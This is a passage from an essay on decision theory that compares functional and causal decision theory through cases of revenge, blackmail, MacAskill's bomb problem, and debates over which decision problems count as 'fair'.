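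The same approach can justify revenge. Suppose a challenger predicts the defender correctly with probability *a*, whatever his policy is. If his policy is to retaliate, he gets 10 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, or 1 + 9*a* on average. If his policy is to yield, he gets 4 when she is right and 10 when she is wrong, or 10 − 6*a*. Retaliating is the better policy if *a* is above 0.6. If she is right 90% of the time, he averages 9.1 with a policy of retaliating and 4.6 with one of yielding. By this standard, he should retaliate even if she misjudges him and challenges him, although yielding would then get him 3 more.

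Yudkowsky accepted this conclusion in the comments on *Rationalists lose when others choose*. He wrote that an agent using his theory would take revenge as well as one-box, if it thought the other party could correctly simulate it. Another reader imagined that Russia had destroyed New York and promised to stop there if the president didn't retaliate. A president who chose among whole strategies would retaliate, and if the Russians knew this, they would have had reason not to attack.

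If theories of this kind are right, an avenger is rational when others predict him well enough, and a principal could get the same protection from a clear-headed delegate. The delegate would still be irrational by the strict definition. He might also rush to adopt his policy before learning about the other side's, and so end up in a commitment race.

### Refusing a dollar and choosing a bomb

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks these recommendations are insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain he will never be in a similar situation again. A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it isn't one of his options.

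A defence of the theory, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, answers that the blackmailer has to work out the victim's decision before she sends the letter, so he in effect makes it first in her brain. If he would refuse, she almost certainly won't send it. An almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one-in-a-googol (1 in 10^100) chance of losing $1,000,000. This is a good reason to want to be someone who refuses. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether it is also a reason to refuse after receiving the letter, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its answer from neutral premises.

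The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more frightening example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because a simulation showed you taking the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

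A functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns to death. His policy is excellent if we judge it before the prediction, because it saves him $100 in almost every case. A policy of taking the right box would be better only if he valued avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But he can see the bomb when he chooses, and MacAskill argues that someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the one that is best for him. By the same principle, a defender should yield once he has been challenged.

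MacAskill's other main objection matters more in ordinary life. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nothing in her mind then resembles the chooser's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist should apparently treat her prediction like the lesion and take both boxes. Most real challengers also predict without simulating anyone. If a challenger judges defenders by their scowls or family names, a defender who follows the theory should yield.

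Many cases fall between a crude guess and a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny difference between two such cases should reverse what it is rational to do. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators are doing the same sums if the sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative".

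Yudkowsky and Soares also need a way to work out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output than it does. According to Schwarz, they don't explain how to do this and treat it as the main open question for their theory. A theory like Meacham's may avoid this difficulty because it compares plans a person could have adopted, and adopting a different plan isn't mathematically impossible.

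Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new decision theory to resist blackmail. If a victim is so proud that he would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay her, refusing is his best choice under causal decision theory. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would have it follow causal decision theory and give it some concern for others. In Newcomb's problem this agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

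This agent resembles the fierce commander who would rather fight than yield. The commander and a delegate who chooses policies would behave alike towards a challenger who can read them both. If the challenger guesses at random, however, the delegate would yield and his principal would get 4, while the commander would fight and his principal would get 1.

### Rewarding choices and rewarding reasoning

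Some predictors punish good reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who rewards only people who always pick the option that comes first alphabetically. These people would get rich, but nobody would conclude that they choose well. Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner for decision theorists. The host offers causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread, but a host who preferred evidential theorists could swap the menus.

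No decision theory can do best against someone who punishes agents for following that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why a person takes only one box, as long as the choice is predictable. They haven't thought of an intuitively fair problem in which a rival theory does better than theirs.

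Schwarz offers a possible counterexample. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory favoured staying childless, the man would probably never have been born, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So he should have children if he follows the theory, while a causal theorist in his place would stay childless and be happier. Defenders reply that the problem singles out functional decision theory, because the father follows it whichever theory his son follows. If the father followed the same theory as his son, causal theorists would be less likely to exist.

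Fair problems are hard to define exactly. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. This person responds only to actions, but a functional decision theorist always loses, while agents who follow other theories may not. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair, but admit they have no general way to turn such a problem into one that is equally unfair to a different theory.

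The challenger in the running example is clearly like the wolf in the mountain pass, because she responds to what the defender will do and not to how he reasons. The employers in Goetz's post are closer to the host of the dinner. The brain scans Goetz foresaw would show an applicant's altruistic bias, but not the other reasons that might lead him to serve his employer well. An applicant without the bias could fail the test even if he would do everything the employer wanted, and choosing his acts differently would not help him. The employer would also lose by turning away someone who would have served her just as well as the person she hired.
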